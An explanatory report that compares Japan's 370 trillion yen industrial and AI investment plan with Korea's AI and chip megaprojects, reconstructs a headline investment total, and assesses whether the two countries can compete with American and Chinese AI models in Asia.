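By early December parliament had not yet voted on most of the money. The July decision set out how the government would fund the plan, according to the Cabinet Office's *Basic Policy on Economic and Fiscal Management and Reform 2026* (2026). Ministries can request money for strategic investment under a new budget category with no preset ceiling. Depending on the project, the state can provide subsidies through long-term funds, sign multiyear contracts, lend money or buy shares. It also plans to be an early customer, for example by buying robots for disaster response.

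The change is meant to make support more predictable. Earlier governments relied heavily on supplementary budgets, which parliament passes during the year, so a company planning a factory could not be sure what support it would get the following year.

*Japan loosens fiscal reins for JPY370 trillion AI, semiconductor strategy* (Li, 2026) reports that the government also loosened its fiscal rules. Its main target is now to reduce public debt as a share of the economy. The primary balance, which compares revenue with spending excluding interest payments, has become a supporting indicator. The state can therefore borrow more as long as the economy grows fast enough.

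The industry ministry requested 7.7 trillion yen for fiscal 2027, including 4.5 trillion under the new category, according to Jiji Press's *Economy Ministry to Seek 7.7 T. Yen in FY 2027 Budget*. The Star's *Ministry seeks unprecedented US$49bil budget* (2026) put the request submitted at the end of August at 7.8 trillion. For fiscal 2026, the government had planned about 3.1 trillion yen for the ministry's policies, including 1.2 trillion for AI and chips, according to Jiji's *Japan Eyes 1.5-Fold Rise in Industry Min. FY 2026 Budget*. The real increase is smaller than the difference between these figures, because the new request includes money that the ministry would previously have sought in supplementary budgets.

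The request gives a rough idea of how much of the plan the state might fund. If the ministry received 4.5 trillion yen every year from fiscal 2027 to 2040, it would spend about 63 trillion, or a sixth of the 370 trillion. Other ministries would add to that, and the finance ministry may cut the request.

Takaichi plans a special account, outside the ordinary budget, for fields important to economic security. It would draw on profits from the Bank of Japan's exchange-traded funds, baskets of shares the central bank bought over many years to support the economy. The bank has decided to sell them faster, and Takaichi said on 6 November that the government would issue "bridge bonds" to raise money immediately and repay them from the extra profits. If share prices fell, the profits would shrink but the government would still owe the same amount. The government has left the design of the account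 and the choice of projects to the budget negotiations.

The government promised a detailed implementation plan by the end of the year, with investment sums and targets for the next five years. On 6 November it chose the priorities. 日本時事新聞 counted 16 and Jiji counted 28 in *Japan Picks 28 Priority Items for 370-T.-Yen Investments* (2026), apparently because officials had grouped related items. The priorities span most of the 17 fields and include chips, vertical AI, physical AI and data centres, as well as games, solar cells and shipbuilding.

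### Why Japan is betting on factories and robots

In its first national AI plan, approved in December 2025, the Japanese government admitted that the country had fallen behind in AI investment and development. It said even some smaller economies were ahead, the gap was widening, and neither the public nor companies used AI enough, according to 김 (2026) in *"AI 뒤처졌다" 인정한 일본…소버린 AI 투자 규모 세계 2위*.

Officials argue that AI competition is shifting toward areas that suit Japan. In 内閣府・経済産業省's *第1回AI・半導体WG 事務局説明資料* (2026), a paper for a government working group, they said that AI developers had competed on scale, training ever larger models on web data. They expect future success to depend more on integrating AI with machines and adapting it to real workplaces.

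A language model can learn from online text, but a robot learning to pick up a part needs records of how camera images, joint positions and grip force go together, and the web contains few of them. Japanese manufacturers can produce these records by running robots in their factories. Developers would use the records to improve the model, better robots would attract more buyers, and those buyers would generate more data.

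This cycle currently has trouble starting because robot makers won't invest in mass production without orders, and customers won't order while small production runs keep prices high. The government therefore wants to buy robots, help the first commercial buyers, and set up mock factories, shops and care homes where developers can collect data. At a meeting with Takaichi on 12 November, robotics companies asked for support from development to mass production, and for several years of help for their customers.

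Japan also needs more labour. Outside Tokyo, the working-age population has fallen by about 15 million in 30 years, or roughly a fifth. The AI policy office cited an estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could save the work of about 12 million people.

Japan's industry ministry wants about 10 million AI robots at work in 18 fields by 2040. The government also wants Japanese companies to win more than 30% of the world market for AI robots, a share worth 20 trillion yen a year, and it wants Japan to become a third force beside the United States and China. Japan has about 70% of the market for industrial robots, but that market is worth only 0.8 trillion yen. In the larger market for service robots, which work in places such as shops and hospitals, its share is just over 10%. Japan's sales in the two markets total less than 1 trillion yen, so they would have to grow more than twentyfold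 to reach the target.

Investment would also have to rise steeply. The 10.5 trillion yen for physical AI averages 700 billion yen a year. Kawasaki Heavy Industries, one of Japan's main robot makers, has told the government it will invest about 140 billion yen in robots and physical AI by fiscal 2030. Spread over five years, that is 28 billion yen a year, or 4% of the annual average the plan requires.

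The factory data argument has other weaknesses. The Cabinet Office conceded that few Japanese companies have put their data into a form AI can use, and that many of the services for doing so are expensive and foreign. Manufacturers may also hesitate to share their best production methods with rivals. China also has plenty of factory data, since it installs more industrial robots each year than all other countries combined.

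Officials also expect the robot industry to become more modular, with customers combining hardware and software from different suppliers. That could hurt Japan, which excels at machines whose parts one company designs to fit together. Much of the profit could then go to whoever supplies the model or the computing platform, which for now is often an American company.

### Japan's national model

In June, Japan's industry ministry began a five-year project to develop a domestic multimodal foundation model, which would process text, images, sound and sensor readings together. The first year's funding is 387.3 billion yen (about $2.4 billion). The developers are the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, a public research body, and Noetra, a new company whose 44 corporate shareholders include SoftBank, Sony, Honda and NEC.

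Noetra launched on 16 July. Financial News reported that the state may contribute up to 1 trillion yen over several years, and that a first model for industry is due in 2027 and a platform for physical AI in 2031. Noetra also plans a computing system with 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors. It has no finished model to compare with Korea's, which independent firms have already tested.

That is a large public commitment even by Korean standards. At the exchange rate 김 used, 1 trillion yen is about 8.4 trillion won, while the Korean government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won in its frontier project and buy 10,000 processors. Korea's project would probably be larger overall if private investors supplied the 11 trillion won the government hopes for, but companies have not yet committed that money, whereas Noetra already has shareholders.

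Japan also supports smaller developers through the industry ministry's GENIAC programme, which gives companies access to computing power for building models. The ministry selected 16 more projects in June. The Digital Agency has been testing Gennai, a government AI system, since May. About 100,000 civil servants can use it, and the agency plans to extend it to 180,000. Gennai gives ministries direct experience of AI in their own work, unlike Korea's free services for the public.

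Kim cited the State of AI Report by the investment firm Air Street Capital, which ranks Japan second outside the United States and China for announced spending on sovereign AI projects, with $20.4 billion. Only the United Arab Emirates has announced more. The ranking covers only projects with published budgets, so a country that relies on private investment can look less active than it is.

Japan's reasons for wanting its own models resemble Korea's. The roadmap for vertical AI aims to secure "AI sovereignty" and warns that relying too heavily on foreign services could send data abroad and widen Japan's deficit in digital trade. It calls for building the capacity to develop foundation models in Japan, but also for investing in adapting open-weight models. Japanese developers can therefore start from a foreign model, whereas Naver was disqualified from the Korean competition for using parts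 of one.

Like Korea, Japan depends on Nvidia. When Noetra launched, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was in Japan to announce partnerships with Fujitsu and the robot makers Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki. The four companies are developing a platform that would let different companies' robots work together. Nvidia supplies the processors, the tools for developing robots and the software that simulates factories. A Japanese model would give the country control over one part of this system, but much of the rest would remain under American control.

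### Past failures

Japan has tried to build national champions before, with poor results. The columnist An Gwang-seop, who otherwise admired the plan, cited two examples. Elpida, a memory maker formed with state backing, went bankrupt in 2012 with debts of 448 billion yen. Japan Display, which the state helped create from several companies' screen businesses, has lost money for 11 years in a row. Elpida's failure is especially relevant because Samsung and SK Hynix were among the rivals that outcompeted it.

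Like these companies, Noetra brings rivals together with public money, but its shareholders are also potential customers. That may help it build something they need, though 44 shareholders from different industries could easily disagree about what that is.

永濱 (2026), in *経済財政諮問会議（2026年7月21日）解説*, warned against providing money without clear discipline or a way to withdraw. His example was the Cool Japan Fund, which invested state money in cultural exports and built up large losses. He recommended strict targets and rules for recovering subsidies, as in the American CHIPS Act. The government has promised regular reviews, but these will help only if ministers are willing to drop projects that miss their targets.

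In *戦略17分野の官民370兆円投資とは？*, 新家 (2026) added that a field that looks promising now may not stay so, and that the plan depends on companies following the state's lead. Spreading money over 17 fields gives some protection against choosing badly, but it also requires the government to judge dozens of markets well, from chips to plant factories.

### How far the two strategies differ

| | Japan | Korea |
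|---|---|---|
| Goal | Revive domestic investment and become a third force in AI robots | Extend the lead in memory, build large data centres and lead in physical AI by 2030 |
| Main investor | Companies in 17 fields; state share unpublished | Mainly Samsung and SK |
| Share for AI | 27% including chips; 36% with data centres | Nearly all of the megaprojects, counting memory chips |
| Model policy | One consortium, focused on industry and robots | Competition between companies, then a larger frontier project |
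| Strongest industry | Industrial robots and chip materials | Memory chips |
| Horizon | Fiscal 2040 | About 2031 for the chip plants, 2035 for data centres |

Handelsblatt's contrast is most accurate on the breadth of the two plans. Korea's megaprojects include nothing like Japan's spending on medicines, food or games, and they depend far more on two corporate groups. A collapse in memory chip prices would threaten most of Korea's programme, while much of Japan's could continue.

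Part of this difference comes from how the governments group their policies. Korea also supports shipbuilding, medicine and entertainment, but not through the megaprojects. Comparing Japan's whole industrial strategy with Korea's AI programme will make Japan look less focused on AI.

The two governments also talk about models differently. Korea has turned its search for a national model into a public contest, and its parliament has argued over who should build the next one. None of Japan's 62 items is a foundation model, and the Japanese government treats models as components of physical and vertical AI.

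Measured by share of spending, however, neither country emphasises models. The Korean state's 4.7 trillion won for the frontier project equals about 0.3% of the roughly 1,500 trillion won for the megaprojects. Japan's possible 1 trillion yen for its national model is also about 0.3% of its 370 trillion yen plan. Japan is prepared to spend more public money on its main project than Korea is.

Korea's plans also cover factories and robots. It would spend far more on chip plants than on AI models, and its robot programme, like Japan's, would train a domestic model on factory data.

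The two countries differ more clearly in the purpose of their models and in how each government chooses the developers. Korea wants a general-purpose model close to the best Chinese ones and has made companies compete to build it, which has already produced several models. Japan has brought 44 companies together to build a model for industry. This has avoided a public fight over winners and losers, but Japan will have fewer alternatives if Noetra's model disappoints.

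Japan and Korea now compete directly in industrial AI and robots, but they are also potential customers for each other. In May, 42 Korean AI companies went to Tokyo to look for business at an event organised by Korea's trade promotion agency. In September, the Korean software company Allganize won approval to list on the Tokyo Stock Exchange.

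## What the 7,300 trillion won total measures

Japan's 370 trillion yen is nearly half of the 7,300 trillion won that Handelsblatt attributed to the two countries. The rest is probably long-term plans by Samsung and SK, perhaps combined with the San Francisco deals, which are sales. If each project is counted once, planned investment in AI, chips and data centres comes to about 2,700 trillion won, a little over a third of Handelsblatt's figure. Companies would pay for most of it.

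### Rebuilding the total

The following reconstruction uses figures that were public by late July, and Handelsblatt may have added up different ones. In June, Jung and other Korean journalists converted Japan's plan to about 3,500 trillion won. The Direction générale du Trésor's bulletin for 22–26 June put the plan at €2,013 billion, or about 3,540 trillion won at the exchange rate that trend used that month. Subtracting 3,500 trillion from the 7,300 trillion total leaves about 3,800 trillion won for Korea.

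The three megaprojects and the San Francisco deals are the obvious candidates for what the total includes, but together they fall at least 1,000 trillion won short. News reports valued the megaprojects at $880 billion to $974 billion, or 1,270 to 1,410 trillion won at the exchange rate used for the deals. The deals add 1,375 trillion, bringing the sum to roughly 2,650 to 2,800 trillion.

Part of that gap comes from exchange rates. Journalists converted the value of the megaprojects into dollars in June, when a dollar cost about 1,540 won. Converting it back at July's rate of 1,447 gives a won figure 6% lower. With the government's figure of 1,558 trillion won, which Theresia reported, the gap shrinks to about 870 trillion won. The second phase of data centres would account for roughly half of that, and the companies' long-term plans match it more closely.

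| Possible Korean part | Trillion won | With Japan's 3,500 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Megaprojects and San Francisco deals | 2,650–2,930 | 6,150–6,430 |
| Samsung Electronics' plan to 2040 and San Francisco deals | 3,825 | 7,325 |
| Samsung's plan and SK Hynix's chip plan | 3,755 | 7,255 |
| Lee's figure for Samsung and SK | 4,700 | 8,200 |

Two of these combinations round to 7,300 trillion won. The first adds the San Francisco deals to the 2,450 trillion won that Samsung Electronics told regulators it would invest in Korea. Oddly, it leaves out everything SK plans to build. The second combines the two chipmakers' investment plans, using the larger figure of 2,655 trillion won that Samsung's chairman gave at the June briefing. Yang (2026), in *South Korea unveils massive tech projects*, a China Daily report, gave both chipmakers' figures the next day. The second sum is more coherent because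 it includes only investment, but it would mean that Handelsblatt ignored the $950 billion of deals that had just been announced.

The close matches may also be a coincidence. At 1,460 won to the dollar, near the late-July rate, $5 trillion is exactly 7,300 trillion won. A German newspaper has little reason to count in won, so the figure could have been converted from a round number of dollars. In that case, the total might even include President Lee's 4,700 trillion won, which together with Japan's plan comes to about $5.5 trillion. A journalist could describe that as "more than $5 trillion".

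### Sales to American companies

If the total includes the San Francisco deals, about 19% of it is money that American companies would mostly pay to Korean ones. Seoul described the deals as orders. Spread over five years, their $950 billion comes to $190 billion a year, more than the record $173.4 billion that CSIS gave for all of Korea's chip exports in 2025.

Adding the deals to the investment plans also counts some money twice, because SK Hynix will pay for new factories largely out of its memory revenue. If Nvidia pays SK Hynix 100 trillion won and SK Hynix spends 60 trillion of that on a plant, the total comes to 160 trillion, although only 100 trillion has come in.

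A single chip can enter the total more than once. SK Hynix sells memory to Nvidia, which builds it into a processor and sells the processor to SK Telecom for a data centre in Korea. The memory is then counted in both the San Francisco deals and the cost of the data centre. The Nvidia agreement includes that data centre, whose cost of about 145 trillion won or more is probably part of the megaprojects too.

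### Plans that cover the same factories

The overlap between the megaprojects and the companies' own plans is larger still. Samsung's *Future BusinessㆍManagement Plan* (2026), the regulatory filing behind the 2,450 trillion won, lists 400 trillion for Gwangju and also lists the company's HBM plant in Cheonan and Onyang, both of which are megaprojects. SK's 2,100 trillion consists of 1,100 trillion for SK Hynix, according to Financial News (2026), and about 1,000 trillion for data centres, so it covers SK's two southwestern fabs and its share of the first phase of data centres.

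The itemised megaprojects come to 1,461 trillion won. Taking out the parts that belong to neither Samsung nor SK shows the extent of the overlap:

- GS and Naver would build 3.4 of the first 8.4 gigawatts of data centres, worth about 220 trillion won.
- The chip research programme, mainly state money, is worth 30 trillion.

The remaining 1,210 trillion won or so, more than four fifths of the megaprojects, should also appear in the two groups' own plans. Adding the megaprojects to those plans would count that money twice.

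The plans also include much spending that is neither new nor related to AI. Of Samsung's 2,450 trillion won, 1,650 trillion is for Yongin and its existing chip complexes, and about 350 trillion is for displays, consumer devices and other businesses. The filing covers 2026 to 2040, so it must include much of an earlier pledge. In November 2025, after Seoul concluded its trade deal with Washington, Samsung Group announced that it would invest 450 trillion won over five years, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung to invest 450 tril. won over next 5 years* (2025).

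Korean conglomerates often announce such sums at politically useful moments. In May 2022, two weeks after President Yoon Suk-yeol took office, ten of them promised a combined 1,041.6 trillion won, mostly over three to five years. Samsung's share was 450 trillion won then too, according to Asia Economy's *Samsung 450 trillion, SK 247 trillion, Hyundai Motor 63 trillion*. A five-year promise made in 2022 would run into 2026 and overlap with the next promise.

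Samsung's current spending suggests that much of its 2,450 trillion won plan continues what it already does. The company said in March that it would invest more than 110 trillion won in facilities and research this year, according to Asia Economy's *Samsung Electronics to Invest Over 110 Trillion Won This Year*. If it repeated that every year until 2040, it would spend 1,650 trillion won, about two thirds of the plan. This comparison probably understates the new spending, because this year's figure includes research and the long-term plan may not.

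### How firm the pledges are

Samsung's filing described its plan as "a guideline for reference based on the current market conditions" and left the board resolution date blank. The Asia Media Centre's *South Korea bets big on AI and chips* noted that the companies were similarly cautious in discussing the southwest. Samsung called it a "candidate site" and SK referred to a location "that meets requirements", while the government announced both as settled.

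SK's figures also don't show when it would spend the 2,100 trillion won. Its chairman, Chey Tae-won, expects it to spend roughly 100 trillion won a year over the next decade, and at that rate the total would take 21 years. Either SK plans to spend about twice as much a year as Chey said, or a large part of the total falls after 2036.

Some of the money would not be Korean. Reuters reported that SK Telecom told regulators it was considering funding its data centres partly with money from overseas investors and "strategic partners", including large foreign technology companies. If an American company financed a data centre in Ulsan for its own use, the project would add to investment in Korea but would be a poor example of Korean spending on sovereign AI.

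In Japan, the main uncertainty is the state's share. The government has mentioned a public contribution of up to 10 trillion yen a year, according to the Direction générale du Trésor. Over the 14 fiscal years from 2027 to 2040, that would be as much as 140 trillion yen, or 38% of the plan. The industry ministry's request for 2027 pointed to a share of only about a sixth, not counting other ministries' spending.

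Whether Japan can afford the higher figure depends on growth. In the government's optimistic projection, the economy grows by nearly 1.8% a year after inflation in the 2030s, and public debt keeps falling as a share of GDP. If the plan has little effect, that share starts rising again in the same decade. Economists at Nomura Research Institute and elsewhere find the optimistic projection hard to believe, because growth has averaged 0.7% over the past 15 years and earlier government projections have consistently been too high.

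### An estimate without the overlaps

A narrower total is about 2,700 trillion won. It includes the 1,461 trillion won of itemised megaprojects and three parts of Japan's plan: AI, chips and the item that covers data centres, which together come to 134.3 trillion yen, or about 1,200 trillion won. It excludes the San Francisco deals and the roughly two thirds of Japan's plan that goes to fields such as medicines, games and shipbuilding.

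This estimate is conservative about Korea because it excludes the chip plants at Yongin and Pyeongtaek and the second phase of data centres. Including everything that Samsung and SK plan for chips and data centres, however old or distant, would raise the total to about 5,700 trillion won, still well below 7,300 trillion. The 7,300 trillion figure also includes every memory plant as an AI project, although memory goes into phones and cars as well.

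### Yearly sums and shares of GDP

The programmes run for different lengths of time, so their totals are easier to compare as a yearly share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. Japan's plan totals 370 trillion yen over 15 fiscal years. That averages 24.7 trillion yen a year, or 3.8% of Japan's GDP of roughly 650 trillion yen. Korea's GDP is roughly 2,700 trillion won.

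| Programme | Total | Years | Per year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's 17-industry plan | 370 trillion yen | 15 | 24.7 trillion yen | 3.8% |
| AI, chips and data centres within it | 134.3 trillion yen | 15 | 9.0 trillion yen | 1.4% |
| Korea's megaprojects | 1,461 trillion won | About 10 | 146 trillion won | 5.4% |
| Samsung Electronics' plan | 2,450 trillion won | 15 | 163 trillion won | 6.0% |
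| San Francisco deals (mostly income for Korea) | 1,375 trillion won | 5 | 275 trillion won | 10.2% |
| Korean chip research programme | 30 trillion won | 15 | 2 trillion won | 0.07% |

The rows overlap, so adding them together would count some amounts twice. The shares are somewhat too high for the later years, because both economies will grow. Construction rarely proceeds evenly, particularly in Korea, where the government wants four fabs within five years.

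Handelsblatt's total is more than four fifths of the combined annual GDP of South Korea and Japan. Spread over 15 years, it is between 5% and 6% of their GDP each year. That is still a very large investment, but much of it would happen anyway. Japanese businesses invest more than 100 trillion yen a year at current prices, according to the national accounts, which is over four times the yearly average of the 17-industry plan.

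Japan's plan has the larger headline total in won, but the table shows that Korea's megaprojects are larger relative to the country's economy and much more concentrated on AI. Korea would invest nearly four times as large a share of its GDP as Japan in AI, chips and data centres.

### State budgets for AI

Public budgets are much smaller. Korea's government proposed spending 10.1 trillion won on AI in 2026, about half of it under the science ministry, according to the training company AI CERTs. The blogger Sangyong put the previous year's figure at 3.3 trillion. Up to 2.4 trillion won of the 2026 money was to go to 33 government agencies for using AI in fields from defence to agriculture, five times as much as the year before, according to *Gov't to spend $1.67 bil. on AI transformation in public sector* (2026).

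Parliament approved a 2027 budget that gives the science ministry 29.7 trillion won. The ministry will spend 9.4 trillion of that on AI, 김 reported in December. This is nearly twice the ministry's share of the 2026 proposal, and about half of it is for the frontier project. If other ministries' AI spending stayed near the 5 trillion or so proposed for 2026, the Korean state would spend around 14 trillion won on AI in 2027, or about 0.5% of GDP.

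Korea also invests outside the ordinary budget. By May the state-run National Growth Fund had approved 8.4 trillion won for AI and related infrastructure, according to w.media's *South Korea pouring trillions into its AI infrastructure* (2026). Part of that money will buy the state a stake in a national computing centre with 15,000 GPUs. The state may get some of the money back because the fund can take equity, so these investments aren't directly comparable with grants.

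The closest Japanese figure is the 1.2 trillion yen (about 11 trillion won) that the industry ministry planned to spend on AI and chips in fiscal 2026. It covers only one ministry but includes chips, which Korea's science ministry mostly leaves to others. Japan's parliament has not yet voted on the budget for fiscal 2027.

The Japanese industry ministry's 11 trillion won and the Korean science ministry's 9.4 trillion add up to about 20 trillion won a year. Handelsblatt's total, spread over 15 years, comes to about 490 trillion a year, so the public money equals around 4% of that. Including other ministries would raise the share, but government spending would still not make up most of the total.

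The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counted 184 government-backed sovereign AI projects in 67 countries, with published budgets of about $84 billion, according to Kim's October report. Handelsblatt's $5 trillion is about 60 times that, but most of it is what private companies expect to spend on factories, whereas the think tank counted budgets for particular government-backed projects. The think tank's survey lists $20.4 billion for Japan, less than 1% of the country's 370 trillion yen plan.

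### Compared with American technology companies

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest a combined $650 billion or so in 2026, according to forecasts they gave investors early that year. Most of that is for AI data centres and their equipment. Handelsblatt's $5 trillion, spread over 15 years, is about $330 billion a year, or half the four companies' total. The narrower estimate, with Korea's megaprojects spread over ten years and Japan's AI items over 15, is about $155 billion a year, or just under a quarter of that total.

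By this measure, four companies expect to spend more on AI in one year than Korea and Japan would spend in four years under the narrower estimate. Buzna (2026), in *From strategic upgrading to sovereign AI*, cited a projection that global AI spending would exceed $2 trillion by 2026. That figure covers more than investment in buildings and machines.

Korea's investment looks much larger relative to GDP, though. The megaprojects in Korea equal 5.4% of the country's GDP, while the four American companies' investment, some of it abroad, equals about 2% of American GDP. The two kinds of investment compete, but they also depend on each other. The American companies fill their data centres with memory from plants like those Korea wants to build, and a Korean plant makes no sense without that demand.

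### The case for large totals

A government can have good reasons to publish a very large number even if companies may never spend all of it. A chip plant needs suppliers, power lines and trained workers, which all take years to prepare. A chemical supplier will hesitate to build beside one proposed plant, but may do so if it expects four. By announcing the whole programme at once, the government tries to persuade everyone involved to start before the first plant opens.

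The totals also show where a country wants its economy to go. The columnist An wrote that he noticed where Japan's 370 trillion yen was going before he noticed the amount. Lee Young-chan, a professor of information management at Dongguk University, told Yang that Korea was trying to treat chips as the basic infrastructure of AI and no longer merely as an export. In his view, developing chips, data centres and robots together could turn Korea from a supplier of parts into a "platform country" for industrial AI.

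That is a good reason to look at how the money is divided, but a weaker reason to trust the total. On 28 June, Fortune (2026) cited a report that Samsung and SK would promise up to 2,000 trillion won over ten years. A day later the figure had more than doubled to 4,755 trillion, mainly because the companies had added later years and existing sites.

Money that companies have raised and buildings they have started are better evidence. The Direction générale du Trésor reported that SK Hynix announced a Nasdaq share listing in June to raise about 45 trillion won, mainly for a fab at Yongin, packaging at Cheongju and new equipment. That is about 4% of the company's 1,100 trillion won plan. On 28 November, President Lee attended the ground-breaking for GS's data centre at Donghae. The government had aimed to start building the first phase by the first half of 2028, so at least one part of the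 programme is ahead of schedule.

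## Whether Korea and Japan can offer Asia an alternative to US and Chinese AI

Korea and Japan have so far sold very little AI to the rest of Asia. Korean companies have won a few contracts abroad for data centres and software, and Japan has offered Southeast Asia cooperation and training. Most developers in the region build on American or Chinese models.

A ministry in Jakarta or a bank in Hanoi seeking an alternative would need a capable model that works well in Indonesian or Vietnamese, and computers to run it. It would also need an affordable price, a licence that covers its intended use and some assurance that no government would cut off its access. American and Chinese suppliers lead on capability, computing power and price. Korea and Japan have a better chance of competing on licences and assurance of access.

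Demand for AI in the region is strong. *AI as Statecraft*, a Japan Herald essay by Mark Esposito and Bruno Sergi, reports that 61% of people in Singapore use generative AI, compared with 28% in the United States. But Asian governments differ on whether to develop their own models. *AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은* (김, 2026) reports that India had chosen 20 domestic model projects for state support by August. By contrast, the head of the Korean office of Singapore's Economic Development Board said in November that the city was not a suitable place to develop frontier models and would attract foreign AI companies to test their products there.

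### Kimi K3 and the standard it set

A week before the San Francisco summit, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, about twelve times as many as LG's K-EXAONE. Moonshot published the trained parameters on 27 July, so anyone with enough computers could run the model.

| Model | Country | Intelligence Index, July 2026 | Average cost per test task | Downloadable |
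|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | United States | 60 | – | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | United States | 59 | $1.04 | No |
| Kimi K3 | China | 57 | $0.94 | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 51 | $0.32 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 44 | $0.04 | Yes |

The costs and the Chinese scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026), and the two American scores come from fnnews' *China's Rapid AI Advance Shows South Korea Cannot Rely on Semiconductors Alone* (2026). Moonshot AI acknowledged in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that K3 was still behind the two American leaders. But the gap was only two or three points, and neither American model was available to download.

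The successor, K3.1 Pro, came out in October. Artificial Analysis had evidently made its index harder by then, because K3 now scored only 44. K3.1 Pro scored 55, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. K3.1 Pro is also weaker in some fields. In Moonshot's own comparison, it scored 38 on a test of scientific computing, while GPT-6 Astra scored 68 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Moonshot released the weights in early November (TechNode, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*).

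Korea's best open model in July, Motif 3, was behind the leading Chinese models, and the government then dropped Motif 3's developer from the national competition. Korea is not due to choose the companies for its larger frontier project until around February 2027. The project's stated aim is to come close to the top Chinese models, but Moonshot gained 11 points on the index in about three months, so those models will have improved a lot before the Korean project trains anything. Japan's national model is due in 2027 and is meant for industry. For general use, neither country can currently offer Asian buyers a better model than they can download from China.

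### Local languages and what developers choose

Few Southeast Asian developers train a large model from scratch. They usually continue training an open-weight model on text in their own languages, which costs far less. Their choice of starting model is therefore good evidence of whose AI the region prefers.

AI Singapore, a state-backed research programme, develops the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages. It built earlier versions on models from Meta and Google, and in November 2025 it released one based on Alibaba's Qwen. The Thai company SCB 10X used both Qwen and Meta's Llama for its Typhoon 2 models. In Indonesia, the technology group GoTo and the phone operator Indosat based Sahabat-AI on models from Google and Meta.

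One reason to choose Qwen is its range of languages. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 119 languages and dialects, including Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese and Khmer. LG's K-EXAONE officially supports six languages, and Vietnamese is the only Southeast Asian one. A Thai developer would have to do much more language training with K-EXAONE than with Qwen3.

Some Japanese and American companies build on Chinese models. The Japanese AI companies ABEJA and ELYZA have both released models based on Qwen, and the American coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, according to Fortune (2026). Japanese developers can still sell a useful product this way, but a customer trying to avoid Chinese technology would want to know which model it was based on.

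Ordinary users often begin with an American chatbot. In September 2025 OpenAI launched a cheaper version of ChatGPT in Indonesia for 75,000 rupiah a month, about $4.50, and soon extended it to Thailand, Vietnam and other Asian countries. A Korean or Japanese chatbot would have to win people away from a cheap, familiar service.

In San Francisco, President Lee offered AI tools suited to each country's language, which would meet a need. To deliver them, Korean developers would have to collect much more Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese text and publish models trained on it. These models would be useful even if they were somewhat less capable than Kimi, because general benchmarks are a poor measure of how well a model understands a Thai legal document.

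### Computing power

K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, which makes the model hard to run privately. An Nvidia B200 processor has up to 192 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes at least nine of them, and a standard server has eight. Each user's conversation also takes up memory, so a practical system would require two or more servers. For this reason, analysts expect few users to run K3 on their own machines, according to Outlook Business.

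K-EXAONE's 236 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fit on two B200s with some memory left over. A hospital that had to keep its records on site could therefore run the Korean model on much cheaper equipment than K3 needs. But Alibaba also publishes Qwen models small enough for a single processor.

Buyers who prefer to rent computing power will find American companies well established. In 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.7 billion investment in cloud and AI in Indonesia, and Amazon Web Services announced $5 billion for Thailand over 15 years. Alibaba runs data centres in several Southeast Asian countries, but China's suppliers are short of processors. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because demand had exceeded its capacity.

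Japan is stronger in data centres than in AI models. Its telecommunications group NTT operates them in Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, among other countries. Korea plans far more capacity than Japan, but mostly at home, and American AI companies may rent much of it. Data centres in Korea could serve Thai users, but that would not satisfy a ministry that wanted its data kept in Thailand.

### Price and licence terms

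Chinese developers have made it difficult for others to compete on price. In July, a million output tokens cost $50 with Fable 5, $15 with K3, $4.40 with GLM-5.2 and $0.87 with DeepSeek V4, according to Fortune. A ministry that generated a billion tokens a month would pay $50,000 a month for Fable, $15,000 for K3 or $870 for DeepSeek, excluding input charges. Moonshot then cut its output price to $10 per million tokens for K3.1 Pro.

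A Korean or Japanese company would do better to charge for installing a model, adapting it to a customer's work and maintaining it, because it could hardly make money by undercutting DeepSeek. Kim reported in December that Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up, plans to install its models on customers' own computers so that their data stays there. Ministries and manufacturers with sensitive records may pay extra for that.

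Licensing offers Korea a clearer opportunity. Moonshot's $20 million revenue threshold for companies that resell K3 is so low that almost every cloud platform reselling the model would need a separate agreement, according to the blog Interconnected. The earlier K2 licence only required large commercial users to display the model's name (Willison, 2026).

A Vietnamese bank could still run K3 for its own staff. A large Indonesian phone company that wanted to sell K3 to other businesses, however, would need Moonshot's permission and would probably have to share the revenue. SK Telecom's A.X K1 has no such restriction under its Apache 2.0 licence. But Alibaba released its main Qwen3 models under the same licence, so a reseller has good Chinese options too.

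### The risk of being cut off

Asian customers have reason to worry about both the US and Chinese governments. The US order in June that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied to allies as well as rivals. The Chinese start-up Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 a month later, and The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) noted the timing.

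On 16 October China proposed its own controls on exports of AI technology, which would add 23 AI technologies to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. The draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on especially sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve defence, central government work or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Companies could export restricted technologies if they met the rules.

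The draft's exemptions matter most to foreign customers. It exempts access to a model through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software use a model on the developer's servers. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft does cover overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology.

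A Thai company could therefore keep using Kimi through Moonshot's API, or keep running weights it had already downloaded. A Chinese supplier might need a licence to install an unpublished model in a Bangkok data centre. A new open-weight model falls between these cases, because its technology is not public until the developer releases it. The draft would simplify licensing for open-source exports, but Beijing could still delay a release by withholding the licence.

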